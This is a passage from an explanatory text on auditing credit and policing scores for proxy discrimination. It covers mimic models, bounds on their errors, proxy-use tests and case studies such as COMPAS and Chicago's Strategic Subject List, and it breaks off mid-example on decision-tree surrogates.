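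The limit applies to the best possible fit. A mimic model that is too simple can also make race appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a different rule gives 50 points to applicants with low or medium debt and 41 to those with high debt. A third of applicants are in each band, and group B makes up 20% of the low band, 20% of the medium band and 80% of the high band. A linear regression that treats debt as a scale from 1 to 3 can't reproduce the sudden drop. If the auditor adds group, the regression estimates a penalty of about 1.7 points for group B, although the rule never uses group. A mimic with a separate term for each debt band would show no penalty. Rudin and colleagues object on similar grounds to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which assumed that the score depended linearly on age.

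### Reading the lender's figures

With different audit data, the same lender's model gives the auditor quite different results.

A mimic model that uses only income and district predicts the lender's scores with an R-squared of 1.00. The auditor can tell from this that the two features account for every score and that the lender needs no hidden input to produce them, but she cannot tell why the formula includes district.

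The mimic's fit from income alone is 0.64. If she has checked the mimic and found that the scores are deterministic, the remaining 0.36 must come from something outside her files. She doesn't yet know whether that something is related to race.

The fit from income and group is 0.77. Low-income applicants average 46.8 points in group A and 43.2 in group B, so the mimic includes a 3.6-point penalty for group B. This penalty arises because group is standing in for the missing district, just as district stood in for group when the lender trained its model, so it doesn't prove that the lender uses race. It does show that whatever is missing differs between the groups among applicants with the same income.

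A rule that used group directly could produce a similar pattern. A mimic of the lender's old rule, which took 10 points from group B, has a fit of 0.61 using income and district, and 1.00 when group is added. To distinguish direct use of group from the effect of a hidden input, the auditor needs the remaining inputs, or queries in which she changes only the group.

The table compares the best fit from the visible features with what happens when the auditor adds group.

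| Best fit from visible features | Group adds nothing | Group improves the fit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The features account for the scores, possibly as proxies. *New model, income and district: 1.00 with or without group* | The model uses group, or a hidden input or override is related to it. *New model with an extra 2-point penalty for group B: 0.98, then 1.00* |
| Low | Something is missing, but the groups' averages do not differ among people with identical files. *New model, district only: 0.36 with or without group* | Group itself is missing, or something related to it. *New model, income only: 0.64, then 0.77* |

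The example at the top right shows that even a fit of 0.98 does not rule out direct use of race. If the lender takes a further 2 points from everyone in group B, district predicts most of the penalty. The unexplained variance is the square of the penalty multiplied by the variance of group among people with identical files. Here that is $2^2 \times 0.16 = 0.64$, out of a total variance of 29.6. Direct use of race lowers the fit less when the visible features predict race better. If 99% of group B lived in district D, compared with 1% of group A, the fit without group as an input would be 0.999.

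If a mimic model's features include a perfect proxy for group, two people with identical features always belong to the same group. Adding group to the mimic then cannot improve its fit, even if the original model takes group as an input.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

For approvals and refusals, the auditor will probably report an agreement rate. Suppose the mimic agrees with the original model on 92% of 2,000 held-out applicants, of whom 400 belong to group B. The models then disagree on 160 applicants. If all 160 are in group B, the mimic is wrong about 40% of the group, and if all the errors go the same way, its approval rate for group B differs from the original model's by 40 percentage points.

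For example, the lender might approve 90% of group A and 50% of group B. A mimic that matches every decision on group A but approves 90% of group B would agree with the lender on 92% of applicants overall. It would show no gap between the groups when the real gap is 40 points. In general,

$$\text{error in a group's approval rate} \le \frac{1-\text{agreement rate}}{\text{group's share of cases}}$$

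The overall agreement between a mimic and the original model puts a looser bound on the mimic's error for smaller groups. With 92% agreement, the mimic could be wrong about every case in a group that makes up 8% of cases or fewer.

For numerical scores, the error in a group's average is at most the RMSE divided by the square root of the group's share of cases. If the RMSE is 1 point and a group makes up 20% of cases, the group's average could be off by up to about 2.2 points.

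These are worst cases. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how unevenly errors fall in practice, using simple models trained to imitate more complex ones on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average. Rebalancing the training data or giving more weight to poorly fitted groups often narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them.

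Equal agreement rates aren't enough either. Suppose agreement is 92% in both groups, but every error in group A is a mistaken refusal and every error in group B is a mistaken approval. The mimic's gap in approval rates between the groups is then wrong by 16 percentage points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the gap equals the difference between the groups' average errors, counting each mistaken approval as +1 and each mistaken refusal as -1. This follows because each mimic decision is the real decision plus an error, so the mimic's gap is the real gap plus the difference in average errors.

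An auditor who has the lender's real decisions and knows the applicants' groups can avoid this problem by calculating the gap directly from the decisions. She needs the mimic only to explain the gap. Before relying on it for that, she should check that it reproduces each group's approval rate.

### Faithful copies that disagree

Even a mimic model that matches every score in every group may not show which features the audited model uses. Suppose the files also record local house prices, which are falling everywhere in district D and nowhere else. A mimic model that deducts 6 points for living in district D and one that deducts 6 points for falling house prices both match every score, but the first looks like redlining and the second like a judgment about the security for the loan.

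Infinitely many other pairs of weights would fit equally well, because the two only have to add up to −6. A mimic could deduct 10 points for district D and *add* 4 for falling prices. The learning algorithm's settings determine which version the auditor gets. An algorithm set to use few features might keep only one of the two, while another might divide the weight equally.

Features in real data are rarely exact duplicates, but many different models can still fit almost equally well. Statisticians call these models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) maps how much each model in such a set relies on each feature. When two features are highly correlated, one may be important only in models where the other is not.

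Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling that feature across records and seeing how much the model's error grows. They then calculate the range of reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to that of a reference model. For mimics of the COMPAS violence score, they allowed errors up to about 10% larger than the reference model's. Scrambling race and sex together raised the squared error by 0% to 56%, depending on the model. Scrambling age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony together raised it by 77% to 261%.

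The range across a set of mimic models is more informative than a single mimic because it shows that no model in the set relies on race and sex as much as on the other three features. But the set includes models that don't use race or sex at all, so the range can't show that COMPAS uses them. Applying the range to COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one mimic in the set relies on these features, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. Rudin and colleagues similarly argue that an accurate mimic that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS does, because they could build mimics that were nearly as accurate without it.

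Fisher and colleagues also propose scrambling a feature only among people who match on all the others, to measure what that feature alone contributes. In the house-price example, everyone who matches on house prices also matches on district, so both features would appear to contribute nothing, although together they determine the 6-point penalty.

Hidden inputs can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the files lack district but record whether applicants use the phone network described earlier, which 80% of group B and 20% of group A use. The lender's model does not take phone network as an input, but the mimic would deduct about 2.2 points for using it, because the network's users are more likely to live in district D.

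An auditor who can query the model can resolve some of these ambiguities. She can invent an applicant who lives in district D where house prices are rising, and see whether the model still deducts the 6 points. The result shows which feature the model responds to, though not why the lender chose it. If she has only fixed records, she should report the range of mimics that fit them.

### Testing for missing features

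Tan and colleagues propose using the outcome model to detect hidden inputs. If the mimic model and the outcome model lack a feature that affects both the score and the outcome, they should tend to make errors on the same people.

A simple version of the algebra shows why. Suppose the hidden input $U$ adds $cU$ to the score and $dU$ to the outcome, and $e$ is random noise in the outcome, unrelated to $U$ and the visible features. After the best possible predictions from $X$, the errors that remain are

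$$r_S = c\,(U-E[U \mid X]), \qquad r_O = d\,(U-E[U \mid X]) + e$$

and their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_S,r_O) = c\,d\;E[\mathrm{Var}(U \mid X)]$$

This is zero if the model doesn't use the hidden input ($c=0$), if that input doesn't affect the outcome ($d=0$), or if the visible features determine the hidden input.

Suppose the auditor's files lack district, and that 75% of borrowers in district D repay, compared with 85% elsewhere, regardless of income. The mimic's errors are 3 points in either direction, and their covariance with the errors in predicting repayment is $(-6) \times (-0.10) \times 0.25 = 0.15$. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two sets of errors, 3 and 0.4, gives a correlation of about 0.13. The correlation is small, even though the missing feature accounts for 36% of the variation in scores, because repayment is hard to predict. With 2,000 files, however, it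 would be easy to distinguish from chance. Of the four scores that Tan and colleagues tested, only COMPAS gave clear evidence of a missing feature.

Their version appears to compare the *sizes* of the errors, which can cause false alarms because some people may be harder for both the mimic and the outcome model to predict. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which two quantities share no hidden cause, but both vary more widely at some values of the visible feature than at others. The signed errors are uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated. The paper's test uses the covariance of the signed errors, as in the derivation above.

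Signed errors can also mislead if both models make the same mistake. Under the rule that deducts 9 points only from applicants with high debt, repayment might also drop only in that band. If the auditor fits straight lines to both the score and repayment, the lines will be too low for medium debt and too high for the other bands. The errors will then be correlated even though nothing is missing from the files. Shah and Peters show that their test is reliable only if both regressions are accurate enough for the amount of data. They also prove that, when the visible features are continuous, no test that keeps its false-alarm rate below a set level in every possible case can detect dependence at a rate above that level. The auditor therefore has to judge whether her two models are accurate enough.

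*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that doesn't require fitting either model. The paper applies it to doctors, to find out whether they use information that a standard risk score lacks. In the lender's case, the test would pair applicants with identical files, swap the scores within randomly chosen pairs, and repeat the swapping many times. If the real scores match repayment better than nearly all the swapped versions, they must contain information about repayment that the files lack. When files are detailed, few applicants have identical ones, so the test usually has to pair people with similar files, which makes it approximate.

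Neither approach can detect a hidden input that has no effect on the outcome. As Alur and colleagues state, scores and outcomes are then independent, given the visible features. If borrowers in district D repay exactly as often as everyone else, the covariance is zero and the test finds nothing, however many files the auditor has. The missing district still accounts for 36% of the variation in scores and lowers group B's average by 3.6 points. The test is therefore least useful for the hidden inputs that are hardest to justify, those that reveal race and have no bearing on repayment.

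An auditor who knows each applicant's group can look for such an input by comparing the mimic's average error in each group. In this example, the predictions of a mimic trained on income alone average 1.8 points too high for group B and 1.8 points too low for group A. This difference appears whether or not district predicts repayment.

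## Formal tests for proxy use

The lender's formula adds 8 points for a high income and subtracts 6 for living in district D. It would look the same whether district is a proxy for group or predicts repayment independently of group. Researchers have proposed several formal tests for proxy use. Some need only the applicants' data, while others also need the model's formula or repayment records.

### Predicting the attribute from the features

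The simplest test measures how well the features predict the protected attribute. An auditor who guesses "group B" for everyone in district D and "group A" for everyone else misclassifies 20% of each group, so her balanced error rate is 20%.

An average error rate can hide a feature that reveals a lot about a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) therefore looks at a feature's most revealing values, or its *local proxy capacity*. In one simulation, the correlation between the feature and a group was only 0.02, but the group made up 78% of the most revealing tenth of records, compared with 20% of all records.

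The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths, and calculates the group's share of each. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold, $T$. A fixed threshold would treat small groups differently from large ones. For a group that makes up half of all applicants, a region reaches 95% if members are 19 times as likely as non-members to fall in it. For a group that makes up 3%, they would have to be about 614 times as likely. Sharma fixes this ratio instead, calls it $B$ (a number, unrelated to group B), and derives the threshold from Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants, then

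$$\frac{T}{1-T} = B\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With $B = 19$ and a group that makes up 20% of applicants, the threshold is 3.8/4.6, or about 0.826.

In the lender's data, group B makes up half of all applicants and 80% of those in district D. District passes when $B = 19$, which gives a threshold of 0.95, but fails when $B = 3$, which lowers the threshold to 0.75. Sharma uses both values as illustrations and leaves the choice to each organisation. He suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, so the threshold depends partly on earlier judgments about what is acceptable.

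The test also requires data on each person's group. Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, and the errors pull a group's estimated share of each region towards the average. In one of Sharma's examples, a group that makes up 95% of a region appears to make up 86%. He lowers the threshold to compensate, but the correction fails if the feature being tested was also used to estimate group membership. An auditor who inferred race from addresses therefore could not rely on the correction when testing whether district is a proxy.

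Testing features one at a time misses combinations, as Sharma acknowledges. For example, the earlier features found in 60% of group B and 40% of group A each have a ratio of only 1.5, so they all pass even with $B = 3$, although 100 of them together restored 8.1 points of the lender's old 10-point penalty. The test also doesn't use the model, so district gets the same result whether the lender deducts 6 points for it or none.

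Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. He proposes adjusting flagged features instead of deleting them. A second model calculates a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the flagged one. In California census data, the test flagged education as a proxy for one racial category. At three settings of one type of adjuster, the adjusted feature kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that education had added. But the lender's model also receives the other features, so a flexible enough model could calculate the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. An adjusted feature can therefore pass the test while the full set of inputs reveals as much about race as before.

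### Obscuring the attribute

Adler and colleagues test the model as well as the data. To measure the influence of group membership, they alter each of the other features until its distribution is the same in both groups. They then run the audited model on the altered records, without retraining it, and measure how far its accuracy falls. For a numerical feature, each person keeps their rank within their group but gets a new value from a shared distribution. If the tenth percentile of income is 20,000 in one group and 30,000 in the other, it becomes 25,000 in both. For a categorical feature, the method moves as few people as possible between categories.

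Changing the recorded district of 30% of each group in the lender's data brings the share living in district D from 80% of group B and 20% of group A to 50% of each. The scores of the people whose district changed move by 6 points. This removes the 3.6-point gap between the groups' average scores and raises the mean squared error in predicting the lender's old scores from 16 to 34.

The result depends on what the auditor measures accuracy against. If the measure were repayment, and repayment had nothing to do with district, the altered records would give predictions just as accurate as the originals, so group would appear to have no influence. Adler and colleagues also offer a *consistency* measure, which compares the model's outputs before and after the alteration. They introduced it because their results on a German credit dataset were noisy, but it also detects influence that leaves accuracy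 unchanged. On the Adult income data, a rival method that scrambles columns directly found no measurable effect of sex on a decision tree, but obscuring sex throughout the data changed 13% of the tree's predictions.

Because the method alters one feature at a time, it can't guarantee that it removes all of the attribute's influence. Suppose half of each group has a car and half has a landline. In group A, the people with cars are exactly the people with landlines, while in group B everyone has exactly one of the two. Each feature is equally common in both groups, so the method would leave both unchanged and Sharma's test would miss them too, even though the two features together reveal everyone's group.

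The test's results are also hard to interpret because it measures any effect of differences between the groups, including differences that a lender may be entitled to consider. If group B had lower incomes and the lender's model used only income, obscuring group would raise the recorded incomes of group B and lower those of group A. Many scores would change, and group would appear influential.

### Association and influence

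Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies inside the model. They divide its calculation into components, which are intermediate results that feed into the rest. By their definition, the model uses a proxy if one of these components is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output.

One of their examples is a retailer that identifies pregnant customers from their purchases and sends them advertisements for baby products. To disguise this, it sends the same advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant but seldom look at advertising. An auditor who compared which customers were pregnant with which received the advertisements might find no association, but the component that detects pregnancy-related purchases would still be in the code.

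For a component $P$ and a protected attribute $Z$, they measure association as

$$d(P,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(P \mid Z) + H(Z \mid P)}{H(P,Z)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For district and group it is about 0.16. The measure works in both directions on purpose. A whole credit file may predict race very well, but race says little about the rest of the file, so the file as a whole isn't a strong proxy.

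Influence is the probability that the decision changes when a component's value is replaced with its value for another randomly chosen person. Suppose the lender approves everyone with at least 48 points, so it refuses only low-income applicants in district D. Replacing each applicant's district with a random person's changes 25% of the decisions. If the cut-off is 50, only high-income applicants pass, wherever they live. District then has no influence on approvals, although it still changes the score of every applicant in district D.

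Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to numerical scores. A component can be any sum of the model's terms, each at its full weight or a reduced one. With $S$ for the score,

$$\text{association} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

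The auditor sets a minimum for both association and influence. The lender's district term has a correlation of 0.6 with group, so its association, the squared correlation, is 0.36. Its variance is 9 out of a total of 25, so its influence is also 0.36. The income term has more influence, 0.64, but no association with group.

This test can detect proxies that work in combination. In the earlier version of the model that also uses phone network, the district and network terms each have an association of 0.36, but their sum has an association of 0.53 and an influence of 0.45. There are infinitely many such sums, and Yeom and colleagues show how to search them efficiently.

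The main practical obstacle is that the auditor needs the model's code or formula. Datta and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. They list four reasonable requirements for a definition of proxy use:

- A model that uses the protected attribute directly counts.
- It still counts if a perfect predictor replaces the attribute.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute does not count.

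No definition that depends only on how a model's outputs vary with its inputs can meet all four. Suppose everyone in group B lives in district D, nobody else does, and a rule adds 10 points for being in group B and subtracts 10 for living in district D. The rule uses group directly, so it counts as proxy use. It should still count if group is replaced with district, its perfect predictor. But the rule then adds and subtracts 10 points for living in district D, so everyone gets the same score, which uses no information about anyone.

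Datta and colleagues therefore apply their definition to the way the calculation is written, which is a serious problem for an auditor who has only a mimic model. In the faithful mimic that deducts 10 points for district and adds 4 for falling house prices, the district term has an influence of 1.00 instead of 0.36, so testing that mimic would give the wrong figure for the lender's model.

Association and influence also don't show that a model uses a feature *because of* what it reveals about group membership. The district term would have the same association and influence if the lender had included it solely because of falling house prices. Datta and colleagues leave people to decide which detected components are inappropriate. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one input as a business necessity and search for proxies that don't depend on it. On one of their two law enforcement datasets,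 the strongest remaining proxy was considerably weaker than the strongest one overall.

### Measuring the distance from a price without proxy discrimination

If district matters because of house prices, its effect should be visible in repayment. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of outcome data in a measure that compares an insurer's prices with the claims expected from each customer's features.

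As before, let $f(x,g)$ be the expected cost of a customer with features $x$ in group $g$. A price avoids proxy discrimination, on their definition, if it is a constant plus a weighted sum of these expected costs over the groups, with the same weights for every customer. A price that merely ignores group usually fails, because its weights depend on how likely each customer is to belong to each group. The measure is the distance from a price $p$ to the nearest price that meets the definition, as a share of the variance of $p$:

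$$\mathrm{PD}(p) = \frac{\min_{c,\,v}\; E\Big[\big(p(X) - c - \sum_g v_g f(X,g)\big)^2\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}(p(X))}, \qquad v_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g v_g \le 1$$

PD ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when the price avoids proxy discrimination. The weights can add up to less than 1, because a price that is flatter than the costs justify treats customers more alike, but they can't exceed 1, because a steeper price may exaggerate the effect of a proxy. In the paper's example, costs rise by one unit with a feature that also predicts group. Ignoring group makes the price rise by two units, which gives a PD of 1/4. A price that rises by three units has the same average but a PD of 4/9.

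The same calculation works for the lender if $f$ is expected repayment, measured in points. Suppose group B repays less reliably, by the amount built into the old rule. The nearest acceptable formula gives 8 points for a high income and ignores district. This leaves the 6-point deduction, which accounts for 9 of the total variance of 25, so the PD is 0.36. If instead living in district D lowers repayment by the equivalent of 6 points and group makes no difference, the PD is zero. Unlike the tests above, this one gives different results for the two situations.

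Lindholm and colleagues applied the PD measure to a motor insurance portfolio with 165,511 policy-years and five ethnic groups. The insurer had recorded ethnicity but didn't use it in pricing. Prices from a model that ignored ethnicity had a PD of 0.00277, or about 0.3% of their variance. The effect was strongest among young drivers in one ethnic group, so a small overall PD can hide a larger effect on some customers. Discrimination-free prices had a PD of zero, but differences between ethnic groups still accounted for 5.3% of their variance, compared with 6.4% for the prices that ignored ethnicity.

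A positive PD doesn't have to involve the protected attribute. If the lender deducted 6 points for an odd application number instead of for district, the PD would again be 0.36, although application numbers reveal nothing about group. An auditor who finds a positive value should therefore check whether the unexplained part of the score is related to group. A PD of zero can also be misleading, because if the repayment records are biased against district D, the estimate of $f$ will include that bias and make the deduction look justified.

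### The coefficient shift

The last test needs only two regressions, one without the protected attribute and one with it. In a regression of the lender's past scores, adding group changes the weight on district from −6 to 0, which shows that district mattered only as a proxy for group.

Often, though, an auditor has only the current model's scores. If she regresses the new model's scores on income and district, district again gets a coefficient of −6. When she adds group, district stays at −6 and group gets 0, even though the model learned its entire district penalty from a penalty on group B.

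The formula for omitted-variable bias explains the difference. The size of the shift depends on group's weight in the fuller regression, and that weight is zero for the new scores because income and district reproduce every score. The weight is also zero for any deterministic model that leaves out group, if the regression includes all of the model's inputs in the right form and those inputs don't determine group exactly. Finding no shift in such a model's outputs is therefore no evidence against proxy use.

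A shift in a model's outputs can have several causes, which the lender's example and the earlier rule based on bands of debt illustrate:

| Cause of the shift | Feature | Weight without group | Weight with group | Group's own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model also takes 2 points from group B | District | −7.2 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| The auditor's records lack district | Phone network | −2.2 | 0 | −3.6 |
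| The auditor fits a straight line to a sudden drop | Debt | −4.5 | −4.0 | −1.7 |

In each case the regression lacks something that group helps to supply: group itself, a hidden input related to it, or the correct shape of a feature's effect. The shift doesn't show which of these is missing, or that the feature whose coefficient moved is the proxy. Phone network has the largest shift in the table, but the model that produced those scores never received it as an input. With real data the auditor also needs a standard error for the shift, since coefficients usually move a little by chance.

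The shift is more informative when the auditor regresses *repayment* on the features. If district's weight falls to zero when she adds group, district was predicting repayment only through group. If the weight doesn't change, district helps predict repayment independently of group.

### Proxies and legitimate factors

Researchers disagree about how to handle features that carry information about both legitimate risk and race. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, use zip codes as an example. An analyst who leaves zip code out of a regression may attribute differences in legitimate risk to race, but if she includes it, she may hide the discrimination she is looking for. Jung and colleagues cite legal scholar Ian Ayres's proposal to include such features but cap their coefficients at a justifiable level, and note that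 any particular cap is hard to defend.

Their own method, *risk-adjusted regression*, has three steps. The analyst first estimates each person's risk from every available feature, including the protected attribute. She then regresses the decision on only group and estimated risk, so that a feature counts only as far as it predicts risk. Finally, she tests how much the result would change if the decision-makers had used information missing from the records.

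Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million police stops in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for black and Hispanic people as for white people, and 1.2 times as high after controlling for every recorded feature. Adjusting instead for the risk of carrying a weapon gave substantially larger disparities. In simulated data where the probability of a frisk didn't depend directly on race, the regression with every control showed almost no disparity. But at equal risk, the odds were 1.6 times as high for black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people, because the simulated officers acted on features that didn't match the risk.

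The lender's formula gives quite different results depending on what predicts repayment. In the table, the formula stays the same and only the facts about repayment, measured in points, change. The last row compares group B's average score with group A's after adjusting for risk.

| Test | Only income matters | Income and group matter | Income and district matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of district D | 80% | 80% | 80% |
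| Scores that change when group is obscured | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| District term's association and influence | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.36 |
| PD measure | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| District's weight in predicting repayment, without and with group | 0 and 0 | −6 and 0 | −6 and −6 |
| Risk-adjusted difference | −3.6 points | +6.4 points | 0 |

The two methods disagree most when income and group both matter for repayment. Under the PD measure, the district penalty is proxy discrimination, because district predicts repayment only through group. By risk-adjusted regression, the formula appears to favour group B, because the actual gap is 3.6 points and the group's true risk would justify 10. The methods rest on different views of whether a lender may act on a real difference between groups, and more data would not settle that question.

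Sharma describes a definition from the US Federal Reserve under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. District meets that definition when income and group both matter for repayment. When only income matters, district doesn't meet it because it doesn't predict repayment at all, even though the penalty is hardest to defend in that case. Sharma instead objects that the same feature could be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another. His own test avoids this by ignoring the outcome, so it can't distinguish the three situations.

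Risk-adjusted regression also depends on a good estimate of risk. Jung and colleagues had weapon data only for people whom officers frisked, just as a lender has repayment data only for applicants it approves. Their main estimates assume that frisked and unfrisked people with the same recorded details carried weapons equally often. The method also needs a decision with a clear, measurable goal, and biased outcome records will bias its risk estimates.

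Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than something it should not predict, such as race. The test recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, turning it into the best available probability of that outcome, and then compares the prediction errors. A pass is evidence that the score predicts the permissible outcomes better. A failure is inconclusive, and Coston says that the method is not a fairness test.

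Her main example is a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but not for race. A version trained to hide race from its predictions also failed, although its predictions correlated at only 0.10 with race and at 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes.

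The failures on race are hard to interpret because a score that contained no information about race could still fail. In the data, 93% of the students were white, so after recalibration even a coin toss would give every student a 93% probability of being white. Its average error (log loss) would be about 0.25 for race, compared with 0.69 for whether a student's grades were above the median, because a common trait is easier to predict than an even split. Coston recalibrates partly to stop such differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but recalibration can't remove this distortion.

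## Experiments on models whose workings are known

When an audited model's formula is secret, an auditor can't check whether a mimic model relies on the same features. Researchers have therefore tested mimic models on scores and rules they already understood, either because they had built the model themselves or because its owner had published the inputs.

### Recovering a formula

The simplest test used a score for how likely a person is to be carrying a weapon when New York police stop them. The score gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if the officer also cited the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the person's clothing. Tan and colleagues applied it to 126,457 records from 2012 and trained a mimic model to predict the scores from 40 features. The mimic's weights were 3, 1 and 1 for the three features used in the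 score and 0 for the other 37. Its RMSE was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 5.

This is about as easy as such a test can be, because the records contain every input and the rule adds them up without noise. An ordinary linear regression therefore also reproduced the scores. Removing one of the three features from the records would have made the test harder, because other features might then have been given its weight. The recovered weights also can't show whether officers were quicker to record a "suspicious object" for some groups than for others. If they were, that feature would carry information about race.

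In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues wrote a formula that adds up the mostly curved effects of eight inputs, and included two more inputs that had no effect. They then trained a large and a small neural network on the formula's outputs and fitted additive mimic models to each.

The large network predicted the formula's outputs with an RMSE of 0.14, on values from about −6.6 to 8.7. Its mimics' curves closely matched the formula and gave the two useless inputs weights of about zero. The small network's RMSE was 0.48, and its mimics' curves matched the formula only roughly, as faithful copies of a less accurate network should. The researchers checked that the curves matched the networks' behaviour by using them to predict where each network would do well or badly. The large network's error rose to 0.17 at points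 where its mimic's curves differed from the formula, and the small network's error fell to 0.42 where its mimic's curves matched the formula.

They ran similar checks on real data. In a bicycle-hire dataset, they added 1 to the target whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network, and found a bump of the same height in the mimic's humidity curve. In a credit dataset, the mimics showed that a network's prediction rose with the number of months since a person last opened an account, when it should have fallen. When they varied that feature in the network's own inputs, the prediction rose for 70% of records.

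The additive mimics did worse when inputs affected the result in combination. Adding three such interactions to the formula raised the mimics' RMSE for the large network from less than 0.1 to 0.35. Parts of the interactions changed the shape of the curves for single inputs. Another interaction, the product of two inputs that each average zero, left the curve for at least one of them unchanged because its positive and negative effects cancelled out.

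The same cancellation could hide direct use of race. Suppose the lender adds 5 points for group B applicants with high incomes and subtracts 5 for those with low incomes. Half of group B has a high income, so these adjustments average to zero. An additive mimic would give group no weight and would raise the weight on income from 8 to 13. The only sign of a problem would be an error of 2.5 points in every score. A mimic with a term for the combination of income and group would fit exactly and reveal the rule.

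### The Chicago Police score

City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* is a public file of risk scores that the police used until 2019. Each score, from 0 to 500, estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as either attacker or victim. The city names eight inputs:

- age at the latest arrest
- number of times the person had been shot
- number of times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
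- arrests for violent offences
- drug arrests
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

Tan and colleagues gave their mimic model these eight features and eight others from the file, including race and sex. The mimic gave weight only to the eight that the police said they used. The outcome model, which predicted real involvement in shootings from the same 16 features, did give weight to the others, so the mimic's lack of weight on them was not because they lacked useful information about shootings.

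The additive mimic's fit was less impressive, with an RMSE of 17.2 points. A random forest did better, at 14.0, which suggests that the inputs interact in ways the additive model missed. That is still far from the near-zero error expected if the eight inputs fully determined the score.

Other attempts to reconstruct the score suggest some reasons. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) points out that one of the eight inputs, "trend", is a number between −8.2 and 7.3 that the police calculated with a formula they never explained. This input had a large effect on the score. *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (The New York Times, 2017) reports that the police also adjusted the scores regularly and did not release all the information the algorithm used. Someone with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably have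 scored about 20 points more by July.

The model's workings are also less certain than in the weapons example, because the description of them comes from the police. Chicago magazine reported in 2017 that the mayor's office said the latest version no longer used gang affiliation, while the police said it did. This disagreement matters little for the published data, where The New York Times found that gang affiliation had almost no effect on the score. Age had a much larger effect, lowering the score by about 40 points per decade. Posadas found that age accounted for roughly 89% of the variance in scores, so almost any mimic that captures the effect of age will have a high R-squared, even if it gets the other inputs wrong.

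### What the flat race curve leaves open

The lender's formula produced a flat race curve even though district stood in for race, which weakens Tan and colleagues' use of such a curve as evidence about racial bias. The Chicago results may even be a reason to suspect proxies. If race was among the features that the score did not use but that helped the outcome model predict shootings, race had some weight of its own once the other features were known. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, a score fitted to the same outcomes without race would shift some of that weight onto any inputs correlated with race. An auditor would then expect a flat race curve in the mimic and a sloping one in the outcome model. The curves can't show whether the score's designers fitted it this way, or how large the shift was.

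Some of the inputs probably carry information about race. Chicago magazine notes that black and white people use drugs at similar rates but police arrest black people for drug offences much more often. The number of drug arrests, one of the eight inputs, would reflect that difference. The police said the scores did not overestimate or underestimate risk for any demographic group. Even if that were true of recorded shootings, it would not rule out proxies, because a feature can stand in for race and still improve the predictions.

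The magazine also reports that 56% of black men in Chicago aged 20 to 29 had a score. This is limited evidence about the formula, because the file covers people whom the police had arrested or fingerprinted and includes low scores as well as high ones. The figure therefore mostly reflects who had come into contact with the police. An auditor could learn more by comparing the average scores of black and white people in the file, or by measuring how well the eight inputs predict race. Neither test needs a mimic model, because the file records race.

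### Why a decision tree can put group membership last

Some auditors prefer a decision tree as a mimic model because people can read its rules from top to bottom. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) proved that blatant discrimination can appear far down the tree. They had expected it on one of the first levels, where it is natural to assume the most important features appear.

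One example is an imaginary bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. The data contain six elves, three of whom earn that much, and four ogres, two of whom also do. The bank therefore approves three of the ten.

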